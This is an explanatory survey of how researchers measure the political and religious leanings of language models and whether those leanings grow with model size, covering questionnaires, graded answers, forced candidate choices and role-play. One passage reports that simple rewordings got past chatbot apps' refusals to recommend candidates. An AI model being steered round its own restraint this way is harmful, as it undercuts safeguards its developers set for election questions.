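# Political, moral and religious leanings of large language models, and how they vary with model size

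## What is measured and what a trend with model size could mean

Large language models are the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For several years researchers have been giving them questionnaires about politics, morals and religion that social scientists wrote for people, and scoring the answers much as they would score a person's. A model's lean is the direction in which its scored answers differ from the middle of the scale, or from the answers of some group of people. The word implies nothing about what a model believes. Much of the interest in the subject comes from the suggestion that larger models might answer in a more left-wing, secular or settled way than smaller ones. Such a trend, if it exists, could have several different causes.

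The World Values Survey, which has polled people across the world since 1981, includes the question "How important is God in your life?" *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) adapts it for language models with four possible answers: very important, somewhat important, not very important, and not important. A language model produces a probability for each answer, whereas a person picks one. Suppose a model puts 10 per cent on "very important", 20 on "somewhat important", 40 on "not very important" and 30 on "not important". *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) numbers ordered answers like these from 1 to 4. With that numbering, the model's average is 1 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.2 + 3 × 0.4 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.9. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) rescales each question to run from 0 to 1, so that questions with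 different numbers of options can be compared. Here that gives (2.9 − 1) / 3, or about 0.63. Many public chat services do not reveal the probabilities, so researchers can instead ask the same question dozens of times and count the answers.

A model's lean always depends on what it is compared with. A model that scores 0.63 is on the secular side of the midpoint, 0.5, but it looks religious next to a country whose people average 0.8.

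A single question is also a weak basis for a score, so researchers combine many. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) places countries on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how large a role religious doctrine plays in a society. The other runs from survival to self-expression values and reflects how free people are to plan their lives without obligations to kin. The map uses ten questions, and each has a loading, a number that shows how strongly the question is related to its axis. The importance of God has the highest loading, 0.70, compared with 0.61 for whether abortion is ever justifiable, 0.60 for national pride and 0.51 for respect for authority. A model that changes its answer about God therefore moves further on the map than one that changes its answer about authority by the same amount.

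### Size, base models and assistants

A language model consists of a long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that combines them with a piece of text to produce a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers train the model by running real text through it and repeatedly adjusting the parameters so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. A model's size is its number of parameters, usually given in billions (B). Developers often release a family of models in several sizes. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes models of 1B, 4B, 12B and 27B.

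This first stage produces a base model, which continues text and cannot yet hold a conversation. After the question about God, it might produce an interview, a list of further survey questions or the opening of a sermon, because its training data contains all of these. The next step is post-training. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) describes one account of it, in which a base model can write as many different characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant.

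Few developers publish every step of this process, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for Olmo 3, which comes in 7B and 32B sizes. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the base model is trained first on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then in a shorter stage on text chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and finally on very long documents. Post-training starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example conversations. This is still next-token prediction, but on pairs of a request and a good response (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026).

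The next stage, preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same request, one marked as better and one as worse, and trains the model to make answers like the better one more likely. Olmo 3 is trained on the pairs directly. The older method first trains a separate reward model to score answers as human raters would, then trains the language model to produce answers that score highly. Many current models, including Olmo 3, go through a further round of reinforcement learning, in which a program checks answers to mathematics problems or runs code and rewards correct results.

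No program can check an answer to the question of how important God is, so if post-training affects a model's answer, it most likely does so through the example conversations and the choice of which answers count as better. The last stage, reinforcement learning, could also have an influence, because Olmo 3's covered general chat as well as tasks that a program can check.

### Why size rarely varies alone

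A trend with size is hard to interpret because larger models usually differ from smaller ones in other ways too, as the Gemma 3 family shows. The last column gives scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning on which guessing earns roughly 10 per cent.

| Gemma 3 model | Training data (trillions of tokens) | MMLU-Pro score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2 | 14.7 |
| 4B | 4 | 43.6 |
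| 12B | 12 | 60.6 |
| 27B | 14 | 67.5 |

The largest model has 27 times the parameters of the smallest, but it also saw seven times the data and got about two thirds of answers correct, while the smallest scored barely above guessing. If a political or religious lean increased with model size, the cause could therefore be parameter count, training data or accuracy. Google also trained all four models partly to copy the token probabilities of another model, the "teacher", which in post-training was a large assistant. A small Gemma's lean may therefore come from a much larger model.

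Release date is another confounder. Google rates the 4B model of Gemma 3 as competitive with the 27B model of Gemma 2, which came out the year before. The newer, smaller model scored higher on a test of competition mathematics (75.6 against 55.6) but lower on MMLU-Pro (43.6 against 56.9). So a newer, smaller model can be more capable on some tests and less capable on others. Google also changed its data mixture and post-training recipe between the two releases. A trend across models in order of release reflects those changes as much as any difference in capability.

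A few researchers have built series of models to avoid this problem. Pythia is a suite of base models that share the same training data and procedure but differ in parameter count. *Pythia* (2023) reports that its developers retrained the suite after finding that some of the smaller models had been trained with larger batches than the rest. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) chose the suite to isolate the effect of scale. However, Pythia stops at 12B parameters and dates from 2023, so it can isolate that effect only among models far weaker than today's assistants.

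### Answers, tendencies and beliefs

A questionnaire directly records only the model's answers, each given on one occasion, to one wording of the question and with one list of options.

A tendency has to hold across many answers, so researchers repeat the question, reword it, and check whether answers to related questions point the same way. Averages alone can't show this. Suppose 100 separate runs of a model each answer two questions, one about the place of religion in society and one about whether mothers of young children should stay at home, and 60 runs give the secular or liberal answer to each question. If the same 60 runs do so both times, the answers are strongly correlated. If the two answers are independent, only about 36 runs will give the secular or liberal answer to both, even though the averages are the same. Libovický proposes checking for this by computing how answers correlate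 across runs and comparing the pattern with the one found among people, whose opinions on such questions tend to be correlated.

Researchers disagree about what a measured tendency describes. A model's answers shift with small changes in wording, and researchers usually treat these shifts as noise and average them out. Johnson puts each survey question to the model in 6 to 20 paraphrases and also averages the answers, but rejects the idea that the noise surrounds a fixed inner state. On this view, the prompt and the model produce the answer together, and an average over paraphrases describes how the model behaves under those paraphrases. Both interpretations give the same number, but they differ on how far it can be generalized beyond the questionnaire.

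Saying that a model has beliefs is a stronger claim still. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words such as "believes" and "thinks" encourage people to see these systems as more human-like than they are. Santurkar and colleagues write of "LM opinions" but do not think models have opinions of their own, only that they reflect those of the people involved in making them. Others use "belief" in a weaker sense. Lopez-Sola and colleagues say a model has a belief in so far as treating it as having one helps to explain and predict its behaviour. They cite the philosopher David Chalmers's term "quasi-belief", which leaves open whether the belief is genuine. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers applies the term to the systems people actually converse with.

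A third group examines the model's internal representations, which can differ from its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out conditions that a representation must meet to count as belief-like. *Represented but misread* (2026) argues that post-training changes how a model turns what it represents into an answer, so the answer can change even if the representation does not.

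Studies of political, moral and religious leanings measure models' answers. Researchers and readers then use those answers to argue about the models' tendencies, and sometimes about their beliefs. For most purposes, knowing the tendency is enough. If an assistant reliably gives secular answers to millions of people, its effect on them does not depend on whether it believes those answers.

### The question in its strong form

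The strongest version of the question is whether models' values become more secular, more liberal or more consistent as the models become more capable, and whether we could learn anything about intelligence from such a trend. The three outcomes need separate tests, because a model could become more consistent while still giving conservative answers, or more secular without changing its answers on taxes.

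According to the World Values Survey, as populations become richer, better educated and longer-lived and have fewer children, their descendants become more secular and more self-expressive. This trend cannot by itself show that intelligence leads to secular values, or that training would change a model's values as schooling might change a person's, because wealth, schooling, lifespan and family size changed together, much as parameters, data and test scores do in Gemma 3.

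### Four explanations and what each predicts

Suppose a study finds that larger models lean further to the left. A philosophically interesting explanation is capability, meaning that knowing more and reasoning better changes the models' answers. If so, the lean should keep growing with model size when the training text and post-training stay fixed. The Pythia models come close to these conditions, since they share their training text and have had no post-training. But larger models also absorb their training text more thoroughly, so if the text leans one way, they may lean that way more strongly for that reason alone. Separating the two explanations requires a second series of models of different sizes, trained on a different collection of documents. If the larger models in that series move further in the opposite direction, then the text determines the direction of the lean and capability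 its strength.

Differences in training text might also explain the whole trend. Larger models often see more data, and developers choose that data with test scores in mind. Olmo 3's first training stage, for example, includes a new collection of academic papers, and academic writing is not a random sample of public opinion. A developer who adds such material changes the mix of documents and the model's capability at the same time. If the text is the cause, models of the same size should lean differently when trained on different mixes, and the trend with size should flatten when models of every size are trained on the same mix.

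If post-training causes the lean, the lean should be missing or different in the base model and should appear or change at some later stage. A size trend with this cause would appear across assistants of increasing size and be weak or absent across the matching base models. Olmo 3 is well suited to testing the timing because its developers released the model as it stood after each stage. They also made several versions from a single base model, including one for step-by-step reasoning and one for ordinary conversation. If those versions lean differently, their shared first-stage text cannot be the reason. However, Olmo 3 comes in only two sizes, so it provides little evidence about the shape of any trend with size.

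The lean itself may also stay the same as models grow, while the questionnaire picks it up better. The Political Compass, an online test of 62 propositions with four degrees of agreement, scores people on an economic and a social axis, each from −10 to 10. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that answers at random, or always picks the first option, scores at the exact centre once the researchers average over different orders of the options. It looks moderate even though its answers don't depend on what the propositions say. Suppose the answers that do depend on content would put a model at −5 on one axis, and the rest are random and spread evenly over the test. If content drives a fifth of the answers, the expected score is −1. If it drives nine tenths, the expected score is −4.5, although the lean in the content-driven answers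 is the same.

On this account, small models should contradict themselves when the same proposition is repeated with its answer options reordered, and the trend should shrink or vanish when only models, or propositions, with steady answers are compared. The distortion can also pull scores away from the centre. Debevc and colleagues note that a model that agrees with everything can drift towards an edge, because the test attaches political meaning to agreement itself.

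## How political lean is measured and where current chat models stand

Researchers measure the political lean of chat models by giving them questionnaires, grading their written answers, making them choose between candidates, having them role-play, and asking members of the public which answers look slanted. Nearly all of these methods place most chat models left of centre, but the results differ on how far left the models are and which ones lean most. For Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI, the results also differ on the direction of the lean.

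### Questionnaires

Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the Political Compass and two similar online tests, SapplyValues and 8Values, to 26 models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and nine other developers. All the models were available by late 2025. They had to answer each statement with only a code, such as "SA" for "strongly agree". The Political Compass has no neutral option, so the models had to agree or disagree. Each model took each test ten times, and the researchers submitted the answers to the tests' own scoring pages.

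On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 models landed in the libertarian-left quadrant, which combines left-wing economic answers with socially permissive ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went furthest, at −6.5 on the economic axis and −7.8 on the social one, where −10 is the extreme. GPT-5 scored −5.4 and −6.1, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −4.6 and −5.5. Cohere's Command R, the only model outside the quadrant, missed it by about half a point on the social axis. Each model's scores varied little over ten runs, with a standard deviation below one point on both axes.

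The three tests give closely similar results on economics. A model that scores further left on the Political Compass also tends to do so on the other two, with correlations above 0.9, and 25 of the 26 models score left of the midpoint on all three economic scales. The exception is Grok 4, which scores just left of the midpoint on the Political Compass and just right of it on the others.

The "libertarian" half of the label is much less well supported, because for language models a libertarian score on the Political Compass mostly indicates cultural progressivism. SapplyValues has a separate scale for attitudes to authority, and 21 of the 26 models score slightly pro-authority on it. Scores on that scale have almost no correlation (0.05) with scores on the Political Compass's social axis. The social axis is more closely related to SapplyValues' scale of cultural progressivism, with a correlation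 of 0.64 between permissive and progressive scores. This fits the social axis's propositions, which cover spanking, abstract art and whether a mother's first duty is to be a homemaker, as well as state surveillance and one-party rule.

Another weakness is that a score of zero on the Political Compass does not correspond to the average voter in any country, so −5 is left of the test's centre but not left of the public by any known amount. In *Only a Little to the Left*, Faulborn, Sen and colleagues (2025) add that there is little documentation of how the test's makers developed the propositions or whom they tested them on. They also object to loaded wording, which pushes people towards one answer.

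They built an alternative from the political items in the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, which are much better documented. Each model answered in free text, and a second model classified the answers as agreeing, disagreeing, neutral or unrelated. For left-wing and right-wing statements separately, they subtracted the share of answers that disagreed from the share that agreed. A model's total score is its result for right-wing statements minus its result for left-wing ones, divided by two, and runs from −1 (left) to 1 (right).

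Suppose 60 per cent of a model's answers to left-wing statements agree and 20 per cent disagree, for a left-wing score of 0.4. If 30 per cent of its answers to right-wing statements agree and 50 per cent disagree, its right-wing score is −0.2. The total is (−0.2 − 0.4) / 2, or −0.3. A model that agrees with everything scores 1 on each side and 0 in total, so a habit of agreeing isn't mistaken for ideology, as it can be on the Political Compass. The researchers also had GPT-4 write a reversed version of each statement. A model that agrees with both "a strong leader need not bother with parliament" and its democratic opposite then counts as having no consistent view.

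Faulborn and colleagues put both sets of statements to 11 models, using the same prompts and the same classifier, so differences between the two scores come from the statements. GPT-3.5 leaned left on both sets but considerably further on the Political Compass, where several smaller models also looked more culturally left. GPT-4 came out close to the centre on both. No model was clearly on the right, and even the most left-leaning stayed well short of the extreme. The models' ranking differed somewhat between the two sets. The reported rank correlations imply that about 80 per cent of pairs of models came in the same order under both sets on cultural questions, and about 86 per cent on economic ones.

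GPT-3.5 agreed with a Political Compass proposition that people who refuse work "should not expect society's support", which counts as right-wing. It also agreed with a World Values Survey statement that government should do more to provide for everyone, which counts as left-wing. Many voters would agree with both. A model's score on a short list of statements can therefore tilt left or right depending on which of two such statements the list happens to include.

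The smaller lean in this study may not hold for current chat models, since the 11 models tested date from 2023 or early 2024. The researchers also dropped about a third of the answers because the classifier labeled them with low confidence. If most of those answers were mixed or evasive, dropping them would make the models look more partisan than they were.

### How wording and format change the score

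"Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?" (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known criticism of these questionnaires. According to a summary in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), Röttger's team found that models' answers flipped when they were forced into the test's multiple-choice format, and changed again when the questions were slightly paraphrased or the models could answer freely. This is a serious problem for a test meant to measure a stable property.

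Kamal and colleagues then tried to separate the influences by giving the test to four small models, of between 4B and 8B parameters, with ten prompts from Röttger and colleagues and varying settings for how randomly a model picks its next word. The settings had little effect on the scores, but the prompt had a statistically significant effect. Sakhawat and colleagues used ten opening phrases derived from the same 2024 paper and seemed to find the opposite. In their seven models, the phrase accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in scores, and the identity of the model for more than 90 per cent.

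The two findings are compatible. Statistical significance means that an effect is probably not zero, while a share of variation measures its size relative to the differences between models. Across the ten phrases, each of the seven models' scores had a standard deviation of between 0.1 and 0.4 points on a 20-point scale. The phrases were near-synonyms, such as "What is your opinion on the following proposition" and "State your opinion on the following proposition". A larger change to the prompt can have a larger effect. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash's average economic score was −5.3 without an opening phrase and −6.3 across the ten phrases. The seven models also included large commercial ones, whose scores may vary less than those of the small models that Kamal and colleagues tested.

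The wording of these prompts varied, but they all required a one-code answer. Faulborn and colleagues also varied the format, using one prompt that asked for a rating from 1 to 5 and nine that allowed free text. Asking for a rating changed scores a lot, and in no consistent direction. The ratings were therefore not the rough average of a model's free-text answers that researchers assume when they use ratings as a shortcut. The order of the answer options can also matter, because models often pick an option for its position or letter.

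Prompt wording affected base models most. The 7B base model of Llama 2 scored as moderately left-wing when told to "give your opinion", but far to the right when told "please respond". The chat models that Faulborn and colleagues tested stayed on the left with every prompt.

Kamal and colleagues trained some copies of their models further on politically charged text and others on neutral text, then repeated the tests, running nearly 2,700 in all. The Political Compass scores often shifted significantly, and they did so about as often after neutral text as after political text. The researchers point out that people do not change their politics after reading mathematical formulae. Any further training may disturb how a model handles the questionnaire, so some of the shift in its score may have nothing to do with politics.

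A steady questionnaire score can also fail to predict how a model behaves in a different task. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles from −3 (far left) to 3 (far right), and compared the ratings with those that media-monitoring organisations give to each outlet. Questionnaire scores did not significantly predict the models' errors. With only 26 models, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship, but it found no sign of the strong one that a single underlying ideology would suggest. On average the models rated articles 0.26 points further left than the reference ratings, whereas one might expect a left-wing reader to find neutral news too conservative.

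The models also recognised far-left articles more often than far-right ones, with 19 per cent of ratings correct against 2 per cent. But the 78 far-left ratings came from 26 models rating just three articles, which is too few to support any conclusion, including that the models are biased.

### Grading written answers

Most people who use chat assistants ask for explanations or arguments. In June 2026 the Washington Post put 30 political questions to six models and checked whether each answer gave only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports the results. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 43 per cent and Grok 4.3 in 40 per cent. Even Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab advertises as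 conservative, gave only left-leaning arguments in 50 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93 per cent of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the other 7 per cent.

Each of the 30 answers counts for more than three percentage points, so the gap between Claude and Grok is a single answer. The gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini is 22 answers, too large to be due to chance.

The main objection to the test is that it asked for language a 14-year-old could follow and limited every answer to 30 words, which leaves little room for two sides of an argument. The word limit had a large effect. In a rerun with other language models as graders, removing it cut GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers to 62 per cent, and also removing the other style instructions cut it to 34 per cent. The rerun then left out questions on which one side's supposed position has little support among its own voters,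 such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources. That reduced the share to 16 per cent for GPT-5.5 and zero for Claude Opus 4.8.

An answer can present both sides and still favour one. When the graders looked for any lean in that final set of answers, they found a leftward one in 73 per cent of GPT-5.5's answers and 30 per cent of Claude's. Most of GPT-5.5's left-leaning answers leaned only mildly, and the graders judged about a tenth of all its answers to be solidly left-wing. The Post's format therefore exaggerated how one-sided the answers were, but GPT-5.5 still leaned left without it.

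The Decoder raises a different objection, that on some topics the position scored as right-wing conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights, so a model that declines to argue for it might be following the evidence. Counting the arguments on each side measures even-handedness, which is different from both accuracy and moderation. For example, Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for military expansion, and the scoring counted this as balance. Whether such balance is desirable depends on what one wants from an assistant.

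Grok's biased written answers have leaned left in some tests but mainly right in another. News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports on a study in which Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's leaned mainly right. Much of the study's headline figure, a 90 per cent failure rate on election questions, reflects factual errors and poor choice of sources rather than political lean.

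### Making the model choose a candidate

Forcing models to choose gives the most extreme results of any method. Before the 2026 midterm elections, the research studio Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races for Congress and state governor, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports that Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92 per cent of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol the Democrat in 97 per cent. The two models agreed in fewer than 10 per cent of races, but such lopsided percentages leave almost no room for agreement.

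A figure such as 97 per cent measures how consistent a preference is, not how strong it is. A model that gives the Democrat a probability of 55 per cent in every race, and always outputs the more probable name, will pick the Democrat every time, just like a model that gives the Democrat 99 per cent. The instruction not to hedge also rules out declining to recommend anyone, which is what the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok did when the researchers put the same question to them. The 92 and 97 per cent come from the interface that software developers use. OpenAI responded that this interface does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. Tapan Parikh, the Cornell professor who led the study, replied that simple rewordings got round the apps' refusals and produced largely the same choices.

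Both models had searched the web before answering, so Parikh reran a sample of 30 races with search turned off. GPT-6.1 Sol declined in five races but was as Democratic as before in the rest, choosing 24 Democrats and one Republican. Grok's Republican lean disappeared. It declined in 27 races and chose Democrats in the other three.

Parikh concludes that GPT's preference is in its parameters, while Grok's depends on what it searches for and which pages it finds. The search records fit this account. GPT more often looked up healthcare and abortion, and Grok immigration, taxes, crime and energy. Grok cited a Christian conservative voter guide in 39 per cent of its answers, while GPT relied heavily on Wikipedia and news agencies.

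However, UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92%, GPT chose Democrats* reports that every request to Grok carried about 1,240 extra tokens that the researchers could neither see nor remove. If these tokens were also present in the rerun, they did not produce a Republican lean by themselves, but they could have influenced which sources Grok looked for. The evidence supports the claim that Grok's lean in this test came from search, but it doesn't show who or what influenced the search.

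### Chatbots in people's own accounts

Tests through a developer interface also leave out the information a chatbot has stored about its user. In the last days before the midterms, researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. Each user's account received a set of election questions twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. The repeats show how much the answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to 3 (favours the Republican side), without being given the memory setting.

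Princeton CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) reports that memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or less than a tenth of a point on the seven-point scale. Answers with memory were at least a point closer to the user's party in 19 per cent of comparisons and at least a point further away in 14 per cent. Few users would notice so small an effect in any one conversation. It was statistically significant for the whole group, but not for Republicans alone.

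ChatGPT behaved very differently here than GPT-6.1 Sol did under forced choice. Only two of its 576 answers to questions about how to vote recommended a candidate outright. The researchers repeated the experiment with 167 users about a week after the election, this time asking whom the user should have voted for. Princeton CITP's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that the number of recommendations rose to 34 in 616, most of them for Democrats. They were as common with memory off as with it on. The researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT was reacting to the past tense or to the election being over. Its earlier restraint looks like a rule about upcoming votes, and the recommendations it gave once the rule no longer applied leaned the same way as the forced choices. In this second round, memory shifted answers towards the user's party by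 0.08 standard deviations, which was slightly less than before and no longer statistically significant.

Users can also get past such restraint by accident. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a voter in West Virginia. ChatGPT told him it shouldn't say how to vote, but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a woman in Los Angeles who called herself a liberal Democrat and asked Claude for progressive voter guides and strategic options. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent mayor, Karen Bass, a Democrat. This is weak evidence about Claude's own lean because the recommendation followed from her request.

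### Role-play

*PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) puts models into situations instead of asking for their opinions. In one of the 20 scenarios, the model is the parent of a girl who captains a sports team and feels that a new rule about gender is unfair but is afraid to say so. In each scenario, the model first reacts to the conflict, then weighs competing loyalties, then states what is non-negotiable as a deadline approaches, and finally explains what it sacrificed. Three judge models, versions of Grok, GPT and Claude, score every response on ten traits, five that the researchers class as liberal, such as egalitarianism, and five that they class as conservative, such as deference to authority. The researchers acknowledge a potential conflict in using Claude as both a judge and a test subject. The combined score runs from −100 (right) to 100 (left), the reverse of the Political Compass.

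Seven of the eight models scored between 25 and 39, with Claude at the lower end and DeepSeek and Llama at the upper end. Grok averaged −8, but its scores varied so much between scenarios that the average was not significantly different from zero. Pressure in the later stages made the models commit more firmly to a position, with commitment scores rising from 3.1 out of 5 for plain questions to 4.5 in the scenarios. It hardly changed their political lean, and the average model moved by less than one point out of 200 between the first stage and the last. This counts against the idea that polite neutrality hides quite different politics that pressure would reveal.

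The zero point of this scale is unreliable. When the researchers gave the judges three responses written as controls, a clearly left-wing one scored 50, a clearly right-wing one scored −62, and a balanced one scored 15.5. This may be partly because the list of traits places "nuanced pragmatism" opposite "moral certainty". If nuanced pragmatism counts as liberal, any careful answer gains points for the left. Measured from the balanced control, Claude's score of 25 is about a quarter of the way to the clearly left-wing response, and Llama's 39 is about two thirds of the way. Grok's −8 becomes a more definite lean to the right. These fractions are rough because there was only one control of each kind, but they show how much of a modest left score may come from the judges.

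The same doubt applies to other studies that use language models as judges. In both rounds of the Princeton audit, for instance, ChatGPT's answers to a set of news questions were rated, on average, about 0.9 points towards the Democratic side. If the judges rate balanced text as slightly left-wing, some of that lean is due to their error. The estimate of memory's effect is more reliable because it is the difference between two answers rated by the same judges, so a constant error cancels out.

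### Slant as readers see it

One way to avoid this problem is to have people judge the models' answers. Khetan and Khetan cite a 2025 survey by Westwood and colleagues, in which more than 10,000 Americans compared pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. The respondents saw nearly all the models as leaning significantly to the left. Many Democrats agreed, so the result does not reflect only Republicans' perceptions.

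People's impressions are also an imperfect measure. When the researchers instructed the models to be neutral, respondents saw less slant, apparently because the answers contained more ambivalent words. A model could therefore look more balanced by hedging more, without changing which arguments it gives or leaves out. The respondents were also all American, and an answer in favour of public health insurance that looks left-wing in the United States might look unremarkable in Canada. But the survey provides a check on the automated methods, because it found a slant in the same direction without relying on a model's judgment or a questionnaire's midpoint. It also found that models were poor at predicting which answers people would regard as biased, which is another reason for caution about studies that use only automated judges.

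### Which results hold across methods

The table shows the main results. Its columns use different scales and often different versions of a model, so only the direction of each model's lean and the rough order of the models can be compared.

| Developer | Political Compass, economic axis (Sakhawat and colleagues; negative = left) | Answers with only left-leaning arguments (The Decoder) | Role-play (Khetan and Khetan; positive = left) | Forced vote (IBTimes UK) |
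|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5: −5.4 | GPT-5.5: 80% | 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol: 97% Democratic |
| DeepSeek | V3: −4.1 | V4 Pro: 70% | 37 | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: −4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8: 43% | 25 | – |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: −6.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 7% | 28 | – |
| xAI | Grok 4: −0.4; Grok 4.1 Fast: 3.0 | Grok 4.3: 40% | −8 | Grok 4.7: 92% Republican |

Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic fall left of centre in every column that includes them. This is hard to attribute to a flaw in one method, because the methods have different flaws. For example, a word limit can make written answers one-sided but does not affect a multiple-choice test, and a habit of agreeing can distort a questionnaire but not a choice between two names. The methods agree most on economic questions, where three separate questionnaires give almost the same ranking. They could still share an error about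 where the centre lies, because most of the tests were in English and defined left and right by Western, often American, politics.

The two tests rank the models differently. Gemini is the furthest left on the questionnaire but the most balanced in its written answers. Some of that difference may reflect a real change between versions 2.5 and 3.1. But the tests also measure different things, because a model can present both sides when asked for an explanation and still choose the left-wing option when it has to pick one. The measured strength of a model's lean is even less stable. GPT-5.5's share of left-only answers fell from 80 to 16 per cent when the instructions and the choice of questions changed, although the model stayed the same.

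Grok has no consistent direction. On the Political Compass, Grok 4 is marginally left on economics and Grok 4.1 Fast is well to the right. Grok 4.3 gave more left-only than right-only answers, and Grok 4.7 chose Republicans only when it could search the web. xAI has deliberately changed the model between versions. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that, of seven chatbots tested with political quizzes, only Grok had shifted noticeably as politics in Washington changed. All the Grok models in the Political Compass tests remained socially permissive, with scores near −6, so the rightward movement there was confined to economics.

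The measured size of a political lean depends heavily on the method, so comparing small and large models is of little use unless both answered the same questions under the same instructions.

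## Whether the political lean grows with model size

Several studies report that larger language models give more left-wing answers to political questionnaires than smaller ones. The trend is clearest among chat models of the same family. Much of this trend is probably because the smallest models answer so erratically that they score near the centre whatever their lean. Some tests show no trend or the opposite one, and there is little evidence about base models.

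### A German voting-advice test

*Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared seven models using the Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool that shows German voters how well their views match each party's. A federal agency publishes it before major elections. The 2025 version has 38 statements on current policy questions, such as whether all motorways should have a speed limit and whether the top rate of income tax should rise. Each model answered yes, neutral or no, in both the original German and an English translation.

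The tool measures the alignment between a model and a party. It counts yes as 0, neutral as 1 and no as 2. The score for each statement is 1 − |A − B| / 2, where A is the party's answer and B is the model's. This gives 1 for the same answer, 0.5 when only one of the two is neutral and 0 for opposite answers. Alignment is the average score over all 38 statements. A model that scores 1 on 20 statements, 0.5 on 10 and 0 on 8 has an alignment of (20 + 5) / 38, or 66 per cent.

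The researchers then turn the alignments into a left-right score, θ (theta). They divide the seats of an imaginary parliament among five parties in proportion to the model's alignment with each. Each party's position is based on where its members sit in the real chamber: −1 for Die Linke (the Left), −0.5 for the Social Democrats, 0 for the Greens, 0.5 for the Christian Democrats and 1 for the far-right AfD. θ is the average position of the seats. For example, Meta's Llama 3 70B, answering in English, had alignments of 79.0, 69.7, 69.7, 38.2 and 25.0 per cent with the five parties, from left to right. Multiplying each by the party's position gives −79.0 − 34.9 + 0 + 19.1 + 25.0, or −69.8. Dividing by the sum of the alignments, 281.6, gives −0.25. All seven models scored below zero, so the researchers drop the minus sign and report this as 25 per cent.

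The scale is compressed because every party that a model partly agrees with receives seats. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored only a quarter of the way to the left end, even though it agreed with Die Linke about three times as much as with the AfD.

θ averaged 9 per cent for the models with 7B or 8B parameters, 14 per cent for the 32B models and 22 per cent for the 70B models. The table gives each model's score, recalculated from the alignments that the study lists.

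| Model | Size | θ in German (%) | θ in English (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7B | 5.1 | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| Llama 2 | 7B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 11.4 |
| Llama 3 | 8B | 13.4 | 12.7 | 13.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32B | 15.0 | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| s1 | 32B | 13.0 | 17.1 | 15.1 |
| Llama 2 | 70B | 16.9 | 21.5 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3 | 70B | 22.8 | 24.8 | 23.8 |

(Three of the published alignments are 62.79 per cent, which no set of 38 answers can produce. Reading them as 65.79 reproduces the averages that the researchers report.)

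The order of the models matches their size, as Exler and colleagues say, but Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek R1 32B are practically level. Mistral also lowers the small models' average considerably, because it answered "neutral" to all but three statements in English. A neutral answer earns half a point with every party that takes a side, so Mistral's alignments were all close to 50 per cent and its θ was close to zero. Without Mistral, the small models average 12 per cent, only 2 points below the 32B models. The two 32B models are also hard to compare with the rest, because both are reasoning models, trained to write out their working before they answer, and the study tested no other size of either.

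Putting the Greens at zero makes almost no difference, though it looks like a more serious flaw because the study describes them as centre-left. If the Greens and the Social Democrats swap places, the three averages become 9, 15 and 22 per cent.

The small number of statements matters more. If a model changes one answer from the side of the two right-wing parties to the side of the other three, its θ moves by nearly 3 points. The study also finds that newer models score 3 points further left than older ones of the same size, a difference of about one answer in 38.

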